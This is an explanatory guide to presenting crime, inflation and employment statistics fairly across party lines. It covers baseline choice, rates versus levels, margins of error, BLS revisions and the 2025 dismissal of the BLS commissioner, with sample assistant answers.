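Claims about record lows need the same care, because a record for one kind of violence may not hold for others. The 2025 murder rate tied with those of 1955 and 1956 as the lowest since the FBI began its estimates in 1936. But that year's aggravated assault rate, 238.0 per 100,000, was only slightly below its 2019 level of 241.5 and higher than in 2013, 2014 or 2015.

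Sometimes the baseline a user wants doesn't exist. BJS redesigned the victim survey and warns that the new results are not comparable with the old ones. *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (Asher, 2026) explains that the new version picks up much more crime. An assistant that compared the old rate for 2023 (22.5) with the new one for 2025 (25.7) would report a 14% rise that came at least partly from the redesign.

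BJS also used the new questionnaire in 2024, so that year is a valid baseline for 2025. According to CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026), the Justice Department called the 25% fall in violent crime the largest since 1973. That figure excludes simple assault, the most common violent crime in the survey. With simple assault included, the rate fell from 28.7 to 25.7, or about 10%, and the change was not statistically significant. Calling the fall the largest since 1973 also involves comparing the new series with the old one. An assistant can report that serious violence fell by about a quarter, but should leave out the claim that the fall was a record.

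### Counts and rates

A growing population tends to have more crimes even if each person's risk stays the same. Over one year this makes little difference. In 2025, the number of violent crimes in the US fell 9.3% and the rate per person fell 9.7%.

Over several decades it matters a lot. The FBI's table of *Crime in the United States by Volume and Rate per 100,000 Inhabitants* gives 1,327,767 violent crimes in 1985. There were 1,119,768 in 2025, which is 16% fewer. But the population had grown by about 44%, so the rate fell by 41%, from 558.1 to 327.6. (The real fall was probably a little larger, because the FBI adopted a broader definition of rape in 2013.)

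An assistant should use the rate if the user wants to know how dangerous a place is or how the risk has changed. The count is better for questions about how many people were harmed or how many cases the courts have to handle.

Rates also come in different units. ONS reports 8.3 homicides per million people in England and Wales in the year to June 2026, while the FBI reports 4.1 murders per 100,000 in the US. The American figure is equivalent to 41 per million, about five times the rate in England and Wales, but someone who compared 8.3 with 4.1 would think it was half. The two countries define the offense slightly differently, but not by nearly enough to explain a fivefold gap.

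### Small numbers in single cities

If a city averages 20 homicides a year and each killing is independent of the others, chance alone would usually produce anything from about 11 to 29. A 40% drop, from 25 to 15, could therefore be due to chance. The whole country has roughly 14,000 murders a year, and the same kind of random variation would change that total by only about 1%.

Real killings are less evenly spread than this, because one event can have many victims. ONS marks several such events on its homicide chart, including 173 victims of the doctor Harold Shipman in 2003 and 96 victims of the Hillsborough stadium disaster in 2016. The Hillsborough victims were crushed in 1989, but police recorded the deaths as homicides only decades later. England and Wales had 512 homicides in the latest year, so adding 96 to one year's count would look like a crime wave.

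Short periods make the problem worse. Axios' *Violent crime rates plunge in America's big cities* (2026) reports that homicides fell 17.7% across 67 large police agencies in the first quarter of 2026, then picks out cities with especially large falls. The combined figure is good evidence of a decline, but the figures for individual cities are much weaker evidence because a few of the 67 places will have dramatic results by chance. For a single city, an assistant should give the number of homicides in both periods as well as the percentage change, and use several years of data if it can.

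### Washington, August 2025

In August 2025, President Trump took control of Washington's police and sent in the National Guard, citing crime in the city. Local officials replied that crime was falling. Washington had 274 homicides in 2023 and 187 in 2024, a fall of 32%. The 2024 total was still 13% above the 166 homicides in 2019, before the pandemic. The city's homicide rate was about five times the national murder rate.

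Trump's supporters could accurately say that Washington had a lot of homicides for its size, and his critics could accurately say that the number had dropped sharply. These facts are compatible, and an assistant should give both.

People then argued about whether police data could be trusted at all. PolitiFact (2025) compared the FBI's figures with the victim survey, which includes unreported crimes. Police records miss many crimes, but the survey couldn't show that crime in Washington was rising because its sample is too small to produce figures for individual cities, as Lauritsen and Lopez explain. National survey results can't show this either, since Washington may differ from the rest of the country.

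Homicide was the best available check, because a killing is harder to overlook or reclassify than an assault. An assistant asked about the dispute could write:

> Homicides in Washington fell from 274 in 2023 to 187 in 2024, still above the 166 in 2019, and the city's rate was still about five times the national rate. Police figures leave out unreported crimes, and the national survey that counts them has no separate figures for Washington.

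### How comparisons change people's judgments

People rarely know whether a figure such as "187 homicides" is good or bad until they see another number beside it. In *Compared to What?*, Olsen (2017) tested how much that other number matters by giving citizens performance data on education and unemployment and assigning them different reference points. Some reference points were historical (how the same place had done before), and others were social (how other places were doing).

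Social and historical reference points both changed how people rated performance, but social ones had almost twice as much influence. Olsen also found some evidence of a negativity bias, in which an unfavorable comparison lowers ratings more than a favorable one raises them.

Later experiments support the social effect more clearly than the historical one. *How Historical and Social Comparisons Influence Interpretations of Performance Information* describes two experiments with professional managers. Those who learned that an organization was doing badly compared with its peers rated it significantly lower than managers who saw the same figure alone. Comparisons with the past had no effect. In *Compared to whom?*, Rutherford, Rabovsky and Darnley ran one experiment on managers, students and the general public and got largely similar results from all three, so the managers' training may not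 explain the difference from Olsen's results.

None of these experiments used crime figures or answers from an AI assistant, so the size of the effect could differ for an assistant answering questions about crime. They still suggest that choosing the starting year fairly isn't enough. If an assistant compares the American murder rate with Britain's when a Republican is president, and with Brazil's when a Democrat is, it could influence users more than it would by changing the starting year. An assistant should normally compare a place only with its own past, and add other places if the user asks for them or asks whether a level is high.

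### A default baseline

Developers can defend any baseline after the fact, so they should choose one before they know which party it helps. A sensible default is to compare the latest full period with the same period a year earlier, which avoids seasonal differences, and then add figures for a longer period to show whether the latest change is part of a trend.

Comparing the latest figure with one from ten years earlier can mislead, because a single year can be unusual. The American murder rate was 5.1 per 100,000 people in 2024 and 4.4 in 2014, so murder appears to have risen 16%. But 2014 had the lowest rate of that decade, and measured from 2015 the rise was only 4%. The range over the previous ten years is more stable, because it doesn't depend on the year in which the decade starts.

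For 2023, the default would have produced this answer:

> The US murder rate was 6.0 per 100,000 people in 2023, down from 6.6 in 2022. Over the previous ten years it ranged from 4.4 in 2014 to 6.6 in 2020 and 2022.

A reader would correctly conclude that murder was falling but still fairly high by recent standards, which wasn't quite the message of either campaign. For 2025, the same rule gives a fall from 5.1 to 4.1, lower than in any of the previous ten years.

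The default needs a few exceptions. If the agency warns that a year isn't comparable, as the FBI does for 2021, the assistant should skip that year. If a series has a break, the longer view should start after the break, even if that leaves only two years. ONS does something similar with fraud, starting from the year to March 2017 because no earlier figures exist. Both ends of a comparison must also come from the same source.

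If an assistant can see the whole series, the figures can influence its choice of baseline. Developers can guard against this by writing a rule for choosing the baseline into its instructions, or by having the database return the same comparison years every time. They can then test the assistant with two invented tables, one in which crime rises and another with the same numbers in reverse order. It should use the same baseline years for both.

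### "Since the president took office"

Many users will set their own baseline by asking what has happened to crime under a particular leader. That is a reasonable question, and an assistant should answer it instead of giving a ten-year average. Because American presidents take office in January, the last full year before the inauguration is the natural starting point.

| President | Murder rate before and after | Change | What the change leaves out |
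|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 5.4 in 2016, 6.6 in 2020 | +22% | The rate had fallen to 5.0 by 2019, and the whole rise came in 2020 |
| Biden | 6.6 in 2020, 5.1 in 2024 | −23% | The term began at a peak and ended close to the 2019 rate |
| Trump, second term | 5.1 in 2024, 4.1 in 2025 | −18.5% | The rate had been falling since 2022 |

The assistant should include the missing fact for each president because it would change what many readers conclude. It makes Trump's first term look better and makes the declines under Biden and in Trump's second term look less like a sudden turnaround.

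A user who asked in December 2026 whether violent crime had gone up since Trump returned to office could get this answer:

> No. The FBI's violent crime rate fell 9.7% in 2025, and preliminary figures show another fall in the first half of 2026. The rate had already been falling since 2022.

The last sentence doesn't deny that Trump's policies helped. Whether any president deserves credit is a separate question, and KIRO 7's *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026) reports that experts find it hard to identify an exact cause. In a post praising Trump, the assistant can write "murder fell 18.5% in Trump's first year back", and for a Biden supporter it can write "murder fell 23% under Biden". It should avoid claims like "Trump ended the murder wave" or "Biden made America safer than ever".

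British governments often take office partway through a year, which makes the starting point less tidy. Labour won power in July 2024, so the year to June 2024 is the best baseline. In April 2026, Sky News quoted the Conservative politician Chris Philp as saying that recorded shoplifting had risen 8% since the election. In the year to June 2026, it fell 2% from the previous year. ONS also thinks that recent increases reflect both more theft and better reporting by shops. If a user asked whether shoplifting had gone up under Labour, an assistant could write:

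> Police have recorded more shoplifting since Labour took office, but the number fell 2% in the year to June 2026. Some of the earlier rise probably came from shops reporting more thefts.

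## Level and rate of change: inflation and prices

A murder rate measures how common murder is, but an inflation rate measures how fast prices are rising, not how high they are. Inflation can therefore fall while prices keep going up. Two politicians can truthfully describe the same few years, one as a recovery and the other as a squeeze on families. As with "debt is falling", listeners need to know which quantity has gone down.

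Agencies measure the level of prices with an index. They track the cost of a basket of goods and services, weight each item by its share of household spending, and set the index at 100 for some base period. If P is the index, annual inflation is:

(P now ÷ P a year ago) − 1

### A worked example

Suppose the price index is 100, 109, 113 and 116 in four successive years, while an index of average wages is 100, 104, 109 and 114. Dividing the wage index by the price index and multiplying by 100 gives the real wage index, which measures what wages can buy.

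| Year | Prices | Inflation | Wages | Wage growth | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – | 100.0 |
| 1 | 109 | 9.0% | 104 | 4.0% | 95.4 |
| 2 | 113 | 3.7% | 109 | 4.8% | 96.5 |
| 3 | 116 | 2.7% | 114 | 4.6% | 98.3 |

Inflation falls in the second and third years, but prices rise every year and end 16% higher. This is slightly more than the sum of the three inflation rates (15.4%) because each later increase applies to prices that have already risen. Real wages rise in the last two years but end 1.7% below where they started.

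"Falling inflation" is easy to confuse with falling prices or with stable inflation. If the index is 113 in year 2 and inflation is 3.7%, the next year could go in any of these ways:

| Index in year 3 | Inflation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | −0.9% | Prices fell (deflation) |
| 116 | 2.7% | Inflation fell (disinflation), so prices rose more slowly |
| 117.2 | 3.7% | Inflation was stable, so prices rose at the same pace |
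| 119 | 5.3% | Inflation rose, so prices rose faster |

The basket gets cheaper only if inflation is negative, which central banks try to avoid. People who expect lower prices may put off buying things, and CNN (2023) explains that this can lead to layoffs and a recession. The US Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank therefore aim for 2% inflation. An assistant shouldn't suggest that prices will return to 100 once inflation is under control.

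In year 3, the government could truthfully claim that inflation had fallen by more than two-thirds, that pay had grown faster than prices for two years, and that real wages were 3% above their low. The opposition could truthfully claim that prices had risen 16% in three years, that they were still rising, and that pay bought less than before. An assistant could cover all of this in a short answer:

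> Prices are 16% higher than three years ago. They are still rising, but more slowly, by 2.7% in the past year compared with 9% in the first. Pay has grown faster than prices for two years but still buys about 2% less than it did three years ago.

### The United States and Britain in late 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publication *Consumer Price Index* (2026) gives a US index of 337.5 for October 2026. BLS put the index at 261.6 in January 2021, so prices rose 29.0% between those months. The latest official annual rate is 3.7%, for September, because BLS has no October 2025 index from which to calculate an October rate.

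These figures support claims for and against both recent presidents.

| Claim | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Prices rose 21% under Biden | Inflation had fallen to 3.0% by January 2025 |
| Inflation fell from 9.1% to 3.0% under Biden | It was 1.4% when he took office, and the 9.1% peak came during his term |
| Inflation has risen from 3.0% to 3.7% since Trump returned | Prices have risen more slowly, on average, than they did under Biden |
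| Prices have risen only 6% since Trump returned | That covers 21 months, and inflation is higher than when he took office |

Cumulative price increases grow with time, so comparing 21% with 6% is unfair to Biden. The yearly averages are about 5% and 3.5%. A cumulative figure can also sound alarming to someone who doesn't know what is normal, so comparing it with an earlier period of the same length is more informative than giving it alone. US prices rose 22.0% in the five years to October 2026, about twice the 10.4% rise in the five years to January 2021, when inflation was mostly low.

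If someone asked in early December 2026 whether US inflation was down, an assistant could write:

> It depends on the starting point. Inflation was 3.7% in September, well below its 9.1% peak in June 2022 but above February's 2.4%. Prices are still rising, and in October they were 29% higher than in January 2021.

UK consumer prices rose 3.6% in the year to October 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Consumer price inflation, UK* (2026). Applying that rate to the October 2025 index of 139.8 gives about 144.8, which is about 33% higher than the January 2021 index of 109.0 in Royal London's *Consumer prices index (CPI) table*.

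Labour supporters can point out that most of this rise happened under the Conservatives. Prices rose 23% between January 2021 and June 2024, the last full month before Labour took office, and 8% after that. Conservatives can reply that inflation was only 2.0% in June 2024. An assistant could write:

> UK inflation was 3.6% in October 2026, far below its 11.1% peak in October 2022 but above the 2.0% of June 2024, just before Labour took office. Prices are about 33% higher than in January 2021.

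These figures don't show how much any government contributed to the changes, or whether pay kept up over the whole period. An assistant would need a wage series with the same start and end dates to calculate whether pay kept up, and shouldn't guess from the price figures.

### Monthly, annualized and annual rates

A monthly inflation rate is the percentage change in prices from the month before, and an annual rate is the change from the same month a year earlier. An annualized rate is how much prices would rise in a year if one month's change, m, happened 12 times in a row: (1 + m)¹² − 1.

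After seasonal adjustment, US prices fell 0.4% in June 2026 and rose 0.6% in September. Those monthly changes are −4.7% and +7.4% when annualized, but prices were 3.5% higher than a year earlier in June and 3.7% higher in September. A government supporter could have said in June that prices were falling, and a critic could have said in September that inflation was above 7%. An assistant should normally lead with the change from a year earlier because it is much steadier. If the assistant uses an annualized rate, it should label the figure and explain what it means.

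Prices fell in June, mainly because energy prices dropped 5.7%. An assistant asked about that month should report the fall and add that prices were still 3.5% higher than a year earlier.

Seasonal adjustment can change whether a price appears to have risen or fallen. In October 2026, US gasoline prices rose 1.0% with seasonal adjustment but fell 0.7% without it. BLS recommends adjusted figures for short-term trends and unadjusted ones for consumers who want to know the prices they actually pay. If a driver asks whether gas got cheaper in October, the answer is that it did, slightly, but it still cost 37% more than a year earlier.

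The annual rate can also change because of how prices moved a year earlier. British prices rose 1.2% in April 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics. In April 2026 they rose another 0.8%, yet annual inflation fell from 3.3% to 2.8% because this smaller rise replaced the 1.2% rise in the 12-month comparison. Economists call this a base effect. Services accounted for the drop. Their annual inflation rate fell from 4.5% to 3.2%, while the rate for goods rose (Office for National Statistics, 2026).

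"Inflation fell in April" was therefore true even though shoppers saw prices rise quite a lot that month. An assistant should mention the base effect if a user asks why inflation fell or wants to credit someone for it.

The United States will probably see something similar in 2027. Prices rose 2.6% between February and May 2026. When those months drop out of the annual comparison, inflation will fall unless prices jump by about as much again. Part of that fall will come from the change in which months are compared, regardless of who takes credit for it.

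### Core inflation and the consumption deflator

Core inflation leaves out prices that tend to swing sharply, to show the underlying trend more clearly. The American version excludes food and energy, and the British version also excludes alcohol and tobacco. In the year to July 2026, US prices rose 3.4% overall and 2.5% without food and energy, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the UK, core inflation was 2.8% in October, compared with 3.6% for all prices.

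Core inflation is useful for judging whether high inflation is likely to last, but it is a poor answer to a question about the cost of living because it leaves out food and energy. These make up about 21% of the American index, and nobody can avoid buying them. Core inflation also makes a government look better when energy prices are rising and worse when they are falling. In June 2026, for example, overall US prices fell 0.4%, while core prices didn't change. An assistant should lead with the overall rate whether energy prices are rising or falling, and add the core rate if the user asks where inflation is heading.

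The United States has a second major measure of consumer prices, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), often called the consumption deflator. It rose 3.6% in the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes, slightly less than the consumer price index (CPI).

The CPI covers what urban households spend out of pocket. The PCE index also covers spending on households' behalf, such as the health care that employers and government programs pay for. Medical care therefore has more weight in the PCE index than in the CPI, and shelter, which makes up 35% of the CPI, has less. When rents rise faster than other prices, the CPI tends to rise faster than the PCE index. The PCE formula also adjusts more quickly when people switch to cheaper products, which usually makes PCE inflation slightly lower.

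The CPI is the better default for questions about household costs, and the PCE index is better for questions about the Federal Reserve's 2% inflation target, which is defined using that index. An assistant can explain why the two differ, but it shouldn't compare one president's CPI inflation with another's PCE inflation.

### What people hear when inflation falls

Many people think that falling inflation means falling prices. A British survey in August 2022, reported in *Falling Inflation, Tight Labour Market, and Recessions* by Runge, da Silva Gomes and Hughes, asked people to interpret the headline "the inflation rate has fallen from 10.1% to 6.1%". Half understood that prices were still rising, but 36% thought they had fallen. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, only 44% also got the rate right, answering that prices were now rising by 6.1%. Most of those who thought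 prices had fallen put the fall at 4%, apparently because they had subtracted one inflation rate from the other.

Stack Data Strategy's *Flawed but improving?* repeated the question in 15 countries in September 2023. In Britain, 55% now understood that prices were rising and 24% thought they were falling. A year of news about inflation may have helped, although the two surveys came from different pollsters.

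When YouGov told Britons that inflation had fallen to 3.2%, only 52% knew that this meant prices were rising more slowly, though 77% had said they understood inflation well. In a 2023 Survation poll that CNN reported, most UK residents thought that 2% inflation would mean costs had stopped rising, and almost a third expected to pay less than they were paying at the time of the poll.

Newspapers can make this mistake too, not just poll respondents. Ryan Bourne, an economist at the Cato Institute, criticized a 2023 Daily Express front page that called for prices to drop because inflation had fallen. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had promised to halve inflation from 10.7% by the end of that year. Inflation fell to 4.0% in December, which met his target but still meant that prices were 4.0% higher than a year earlier.

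An assistant that writes "inflation is down" is therefore accurate, but perhaps a quarter to a third of readers will misunderstand it. A few extra words would change what they conclude, so those words count as material context. *Public Understanding of Economics and Economic Statistics After the COVID-19 Pandemic* (da Silva Gomes, 2023) suggests "prices are still going up, just not as quickly". This wording is probably clearer because it states the direction of prices, but people's trouble with one headline doesn't prove how well they would understand another. AI developers could compare the two wordings cheaply by showing each to a different group and asking whether prices had risen or fallen.

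Clearer wording may not change people's wider beliefs about the economy. In several of the countries Stack Data Strategy surveyed, including the UK, people who understood the headline were less likely than others to expect the inflation that official forecasters predicted.

### Why inflation feels higher than the official rate

In the 2022 British survey, 59% of people felt that inflation was higher than the official figures. Several of the likely reasons don't involve a mistake about prices, so an assistant shouldn't assume that these people are misinformed.

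Many people use the word "inflation" differently from economists. In December 2023, YouGov found that 53% of Americans took it to mean how much prices had risen, and 38% took it to mean how fast they were rising now. People also think further back than economists do. Morning Consult found that most US consumers compare prices with those of at least two years ago, and most often with those of four years ago. In October 2026, a four-year comparison would have shown a 13% rise, while the news reported an annual rate of 3.7%.

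Households also buy different things. In the year to October 2026, US gasoline prices rose 37.4%, new vehicle prices rose 0.7% and used vehicle prices fell 3.3%. A commuter who already owned a car would have noticed only the first. Poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on energy, as an economist at the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, points out in Xinhua's *Britain's CPI up 3.6 pct in October on higher transport costs* (2026). The official rate is an average, so it can be correct and still understate the price increases many families face.

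People's concern about inflation also depends on their pay. Stantcheva (2024) describes a 1990s study in which the economist Robert Shiller found that people worried about inflation mainly because they saw prices rise while their wages stagnated. In Morning Consult's survey, about three in five people said their wages hadn't kept up with prices. This result is evidence of how people feel about their pay, and an assistant shouldn't present it as a measure of real wages.

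Politics also affects what people report about prices. In YouGov's December 2023 poll, when Biden was president, 73% of Republicans but only 43% of Democrats said prices were still increasing a lot. Both groups faced the same national inflation rate, and differences in what they bought are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Stantcheva also found that attitudes to inflation split sharply along party lines.

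Confusion between the level of prices and their rate of change explains less of this than it might seem to. YouGov found that 67% of people who defined inflation as past price increases said prices were still rising a lot, but so did 58% of those who defined it as current increases. Outside the Beltway's *If Inflation is Down, Why Are Prices Up?* quotes a journalist who doubts that enough people confuse high prices with high inflation to explain the polls.

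YouGov treated the public as mistaken because official figures showed prices rising only 0% and 0.1% in the latest two months. But the annual rate was still 3.1%, and whether that counts as "a lot" is a matter of opinion. Ipsos' *Gas prices are falling, and people are starting to notice* reports a clearer mistake, with 56% of Americans thinking gas prices were going up although they had fallen over the past year.

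If a user writes that inflation is out of control because groceries cost so much more than they used to, an assistant should first acknowledge that groceries do cost more. It can look up how much grocery prices have risen since the date the user has in mind, then give the latest annual inflation rate. Replying only that "inflation is 3.7%" would answer a complaint about price levels with a figure for how fast prices are rising.

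### When to give both

The level and the rate answer different questions, and many questions need only one of them. If a user asks for the US inflation rate, "prices were 3.7% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier" is enough, and it makes clear that prices went up. Writing for the UK's statistics office, Jenkins (2022) similarly explains in *Inflation* that 8% inflation means something that cost £100 a year ago now costs £108. If a user asks what $100 of shopping in January 2021 would cost now, the answer is about $129, and the annual rate would add nothing useful.

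**An assistant should give both the price level and the inflation rate when the user asks whether prices or inflation are getting better, or asks about a government's record on the cost of living.** Either figure alone would mislead many readers. The assistant should also give both when it reports that inflation has fallen, although "prices are still rising, but more slowly" may be enough if the user wants only a sentence.

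The level also needs a starting date. US prices were up 29.0% since January 2021 but 22.0% since October 2021, because they rose quickly in the months between. Five years is a reasonable default when the user hasn't named a president or a date, since BLS has published that comparison and it doesn't start at a president's inauguration.

The same distinction applies when users want help making a political argument. For a post praising Biden, an assistant can write "inflation fell from 9.1% to 3.0%, so prices were rising much more slowly by the time he left", but not "Biden brought prices down". For a post attacking him, it can write "prices rose 21% in four years", but not "Biden left us with 21% inflation".

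## Uncertain, revised and distrusted figures

Most official figures on jobs and prices are estimates. Agencies calculate them from samples, publish them before all the data have arrived and correct them later. Someone who saw the estimate of US job growth for September 2026 change from 29,000 to 60,000 and then to 3,000 might wonder whether BLS knows the real number, or whether someone is making it up. An assistant should be able to explain ordinary uncertainty without dismissing the possibility of fraud, because some governments have falsified their statistics.

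### When "jobs rose" goes too far

A survey's result depends partly on which employers happen to be in the sample. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one possible sample to another. Agencies use it to put an interval around the estimate:

90% interval = estimate ± 1.645 × standard error

The BLS margin of error for the monthly change in payroll jobs is 122,000 at the 90% confidence level. If BLS drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 90% of the intervals would contain the number that a complete count would give. A 90% margin is 1.645 times the standard error, so the standard error is about 74,000. A 95% margin uses 1.96 instead.

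"Jobs rose" is well supported only if the estimated gain is more than 122,000, because only then is the whole confidence interval above zero. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a gain of 50,000 as an example of one too small to show with confidence that employment increased. The agency follows the same rule in its own wording. The table applies the October 2026 margin of error to four first estimates.

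| Month | First estimate | 90% interval | BLS's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | +64,000 | −58,000 to +186,000 | "changed little" |
| December 2025 | +50,000 | −72,000 to +172,000 | "changed little" |
| October 2026 | +165,000 | +43,000 to +287,000 | "rose" |
| November 2026 | −6,000 | −128,000 to +116,000 | "essentially unchanged" |

The last interval includes the 90,000 new jobs that economists had expected for November 2026, so hiring may have been as strong as forecast, although PBS News reported that it had "unexpectedly stalled". The interval also includes a loss of 100,000 jobs, so even "essentially unchanged" is a little too confident. An assistant could write "the survey showed no clear change in jobs" and give the estimate of −6,000 if the user wants a number. It should apply the same threshold whichever party benefits.

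The unemployment rate also has a margin of error. BLS puts it at about 0.3 percentage points for a monthly change when unemployment is around 6%, and it is slightly smaller when unemployment is lower. The fall from 4.1% to 4.0% in November 2026 is well within that margin.

Halving a survey's margin of error takes about four times as many respondents, since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Looking at a longer period is easier, because real changes add up while random errors partly cancel out.

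These margins cover only sampling error. They leave out mistakes in people's answers, groups the survey misses and employers who reply late, so the full uncertainty is larger.

### From the first estimate to the tax records

BLS publishes several versions of each month's job growth figure. *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (Pinheiro and Quinlan, 2026) describes the process and gives recent response rates.

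1. BLS publishes a first estimate when just over 55% of the employers in the survey have replied.
2. A month later, it publishes a second estimate based on replies from about 91%.
3. A month after that, it publishes a third, based on more than 93%. It also recalculates the seasonal adjustment each time.
4. Every February, it corrects its estimate for the previous March to match the unemployment insurance tax records. This is the annual benchmark.

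BLS first put job growth in November 2025 at 64,000. It lowered the figure to 56,000 and then, in February 2026, to 41,000, according to the BLS release reprinted in The Big Game Hunter's *Employment Situation Summary* (2026). Late replies, new seasonal factors and the benchmark contributed to the last change.

The benchmark directly corrects only March, so BLS has to decide what to do with the months before it. It assumes that the error built up evenly since the previous March. If the March revision is R, BLS changes the employment level k months after the previous March by:

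(k ÷ 12) × R

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) lowered the estimate of employment in March 2025 by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%. The bureau spread the revision evenly over the preceding year, which reduced each month's job growth by about 72,000. Before seasonal adjustment, this lowered the employment estimate by about 72,000 for April 2024, 431,000 for September 2024 and 790,000 for February 2025. A monthly error of 72,000 is smaller than the margin of sampling error, so it would be hard to notice in a single month, but it adds up to 862,000 over a year.

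New businesses are one source of such errors. BLS adds them to its sample only twice a year, and a business that has closed may look like one that hasn't replied. BLS uses a statistical model to estimate the jobs its sample misses. If more businesses close or fewer open than the model predicts, the estimates will be too high month after month. Starting with data for January 2026, BLS changed the model to use current survey information each month, as it had announced in *Upcoming Changes to the Establishment Survey Birth-Death Model* (2025).

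BLS also publishes a preliminary estimate of each benchmark revision about six months before the final one. The estimate doesn't change the official figures, and the final revision can be quite different.

| Benchmark month | Preliminary revision | Final revision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 |
| March 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 |
| March 2026 | −79,000 | Due in February 2027 |

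The final figure for 2024 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025). An assistant that quotes the widely reported 818,000 or 911,000 today is using a superseded number.

A revision that is small relative to total employment can greatly change a year's reported job growth. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026, BLS cut its figure for jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The 403,000-job revision was about 0.25% of all payroll jobs but more than two-thirds of the growth BLS had previously reported.

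An assistant should write "BLS had overestimated employment by 862,000, or 0.5%", not "862,000 jobs disappeared", because those jobs had never existed.

Pinheiro and Quinlan tested whether revisions have become abnormal and found no structural break between 1980 and 2025. The March 2025 revision was just outside the ±0.5% range they treat as normal. On average, monthly job growth figures ended up about 7,000 higher than the first estimates, so there is no sign that first estimates are consistently too high or too low. But a quarter of months were revised down by at least 58,000 jobs, and another quarter were revised up by at least 67,000.

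Even a normal revision can cause problems for people who need the figures quickly. *Stakeholders Said Jobs Report Generally Meets Their Needs* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that users were broadly satisfied with the jobs report, but that large revisions sometimes made it less useful for timely decisions. It also warned about falling survey response rates.

An assistant should use the latest revision to describe what happened, but it should judge whether someone told the truth by the figures available when they spoke. A politician who said in January 2026 that employers had added 584,000 jobs in 2025 was correctly quoting the official number at the time.

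### The dismissal of August 2025

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak job growth for July. It also lowered its figures for May and June by 125,000 and 133,000 jobs, according to Fleisher, who writes the newsletter Wake Up To Politics. President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. Biden had nominated her, and the Senate had confirmed her in January 2024.

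The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump called the numbers "rigged" and "totally political". He said the main reason for the dismissal was the agency's performance under Biden, especially its overestimate of 818,000 jobs.

So he accused BLS of making his own record look too weak and Biden's look too strong. The timing weakens the second accusation, because BLS announced the 818,000 figure in August 2024, during the presidential campaign, when it was bad news for the Democrats. An agency trying to help them would have had good reason to wait.

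Former officials from both parties' administrations rejected the accusation. William Beach, who was commissioner in Trump's first term, said in KVPR's *Former BLS commissioner says it’s not possible to rig jobs numbers* (2025) that he and every commissioner before him had been "locked out" of preparing the figures. The Dispatch reported that many career staff share the work and that the commissioner sees the final results only two days before publication. Beach and Erica Groshen, who held the job under Barack Obama, called the firing "baseless" in a joint letter that PolitiFact quoted.

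Beach's claim that rigging is "not possible" seems slightly too strong. A commissioner who can't change a number might still influence methods, budgets or hiring. Former officials also have an interest in defending the agency where they worked.

The tax records are better evidence, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles them separately from the survey and nearly all employers must file them. If BLS had hidden jobs in the summer of 2025, the records should later have shown more jobs than the survey did. Instead, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026) found 79,000 fewer in March 2026. This makes it unlikely that BLS hid a large number of jobs, though it can't prove that BLS reported every monthly figure honestly.

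The history of errors doesn't suggest a partisan pattern either. The Daily Economy's *Are the BLS and Other Government Statistical Agencies Partisan?* compared errors in the payroll figures under presidents of each party. Only five exceeded 0.5%, and two of those coincided with economic shocks. Of the other three, one helped a Democratic president, one helped a Republican and one hurt a Republican, though three cases are too few to prove much.

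### The agency since then

Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), to lead the agency, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto 51 to 47 on August 7, 2026 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Matsumoto had worked at BLS since 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump chose him. He told senators that career staff would approve any change of method and that BLS would announce it in advance.

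BLS has kept publishing figures that are unwelcome to the White House. Hours before the confirmation vote, it lowered its job figures for May and June 2026 by the largest amount since the revisions that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. In December it lowered the figures for September and October by another 78,000 jobs. Mutikani reported in August that there was no evidence of manipulation.

The agency's capacity is a more serious concern. More than a third of its senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026. It has cut the number of prices it samples for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reports that experts expect it to take time to replace the lost expertise.

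Groshen also worries about a plan to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees, which could make career statisticians easier to fire. That would make future interference easier, but the plan isn't evidence that anyone has already interfered.

BLS has also broken its own rules on releasing data. In May 2024 it published inflation data too early, and 72 internet service providers could access them, according to *U.S. Department of Labor, Office of Inspector General Finds BLS Reduced Risk* (2026). This was a failure because traders could profit from seeing the data first, but it isn't evidence that BLS changed the figures.

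### Missing interviews

The 2025 government shutdown left a gap in the jobs data as well as in the price data. BLS has no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first month it has ever missed. The employer survey does have a figure for that month, a loss of 140,000 jobs, because employers keep payroll records that they can report later. The unemployment rate comes from the household survey, which asks people about a particular week, and their answers become less reliable as they forget.

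If a user asks for the missing rate, an assistant could write:

> The US has no official unemployment rate for October 2025 because the government shutdown prevented the survey. The rate for November 2025 was 4.5%.

BLS first reported a November unemployment rate of 4.6%, then lowered it to 4.5% in January 2026 when it updated its seasonal adjustment. As with the missing inflation rate, the assistant should say that any estimate it gives for October is its own.

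Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures unemployment with the Labour Force Survey, which got replies from only about 17% of the households it approached in the third quarter of 2023. The ONS suspended the survey's estimates that October and temporarily published figures based on tax and benefit records. It resumed the estimates in February 2024 but labelled them "official statistics in development" to warn users that they were less reliable than usual.

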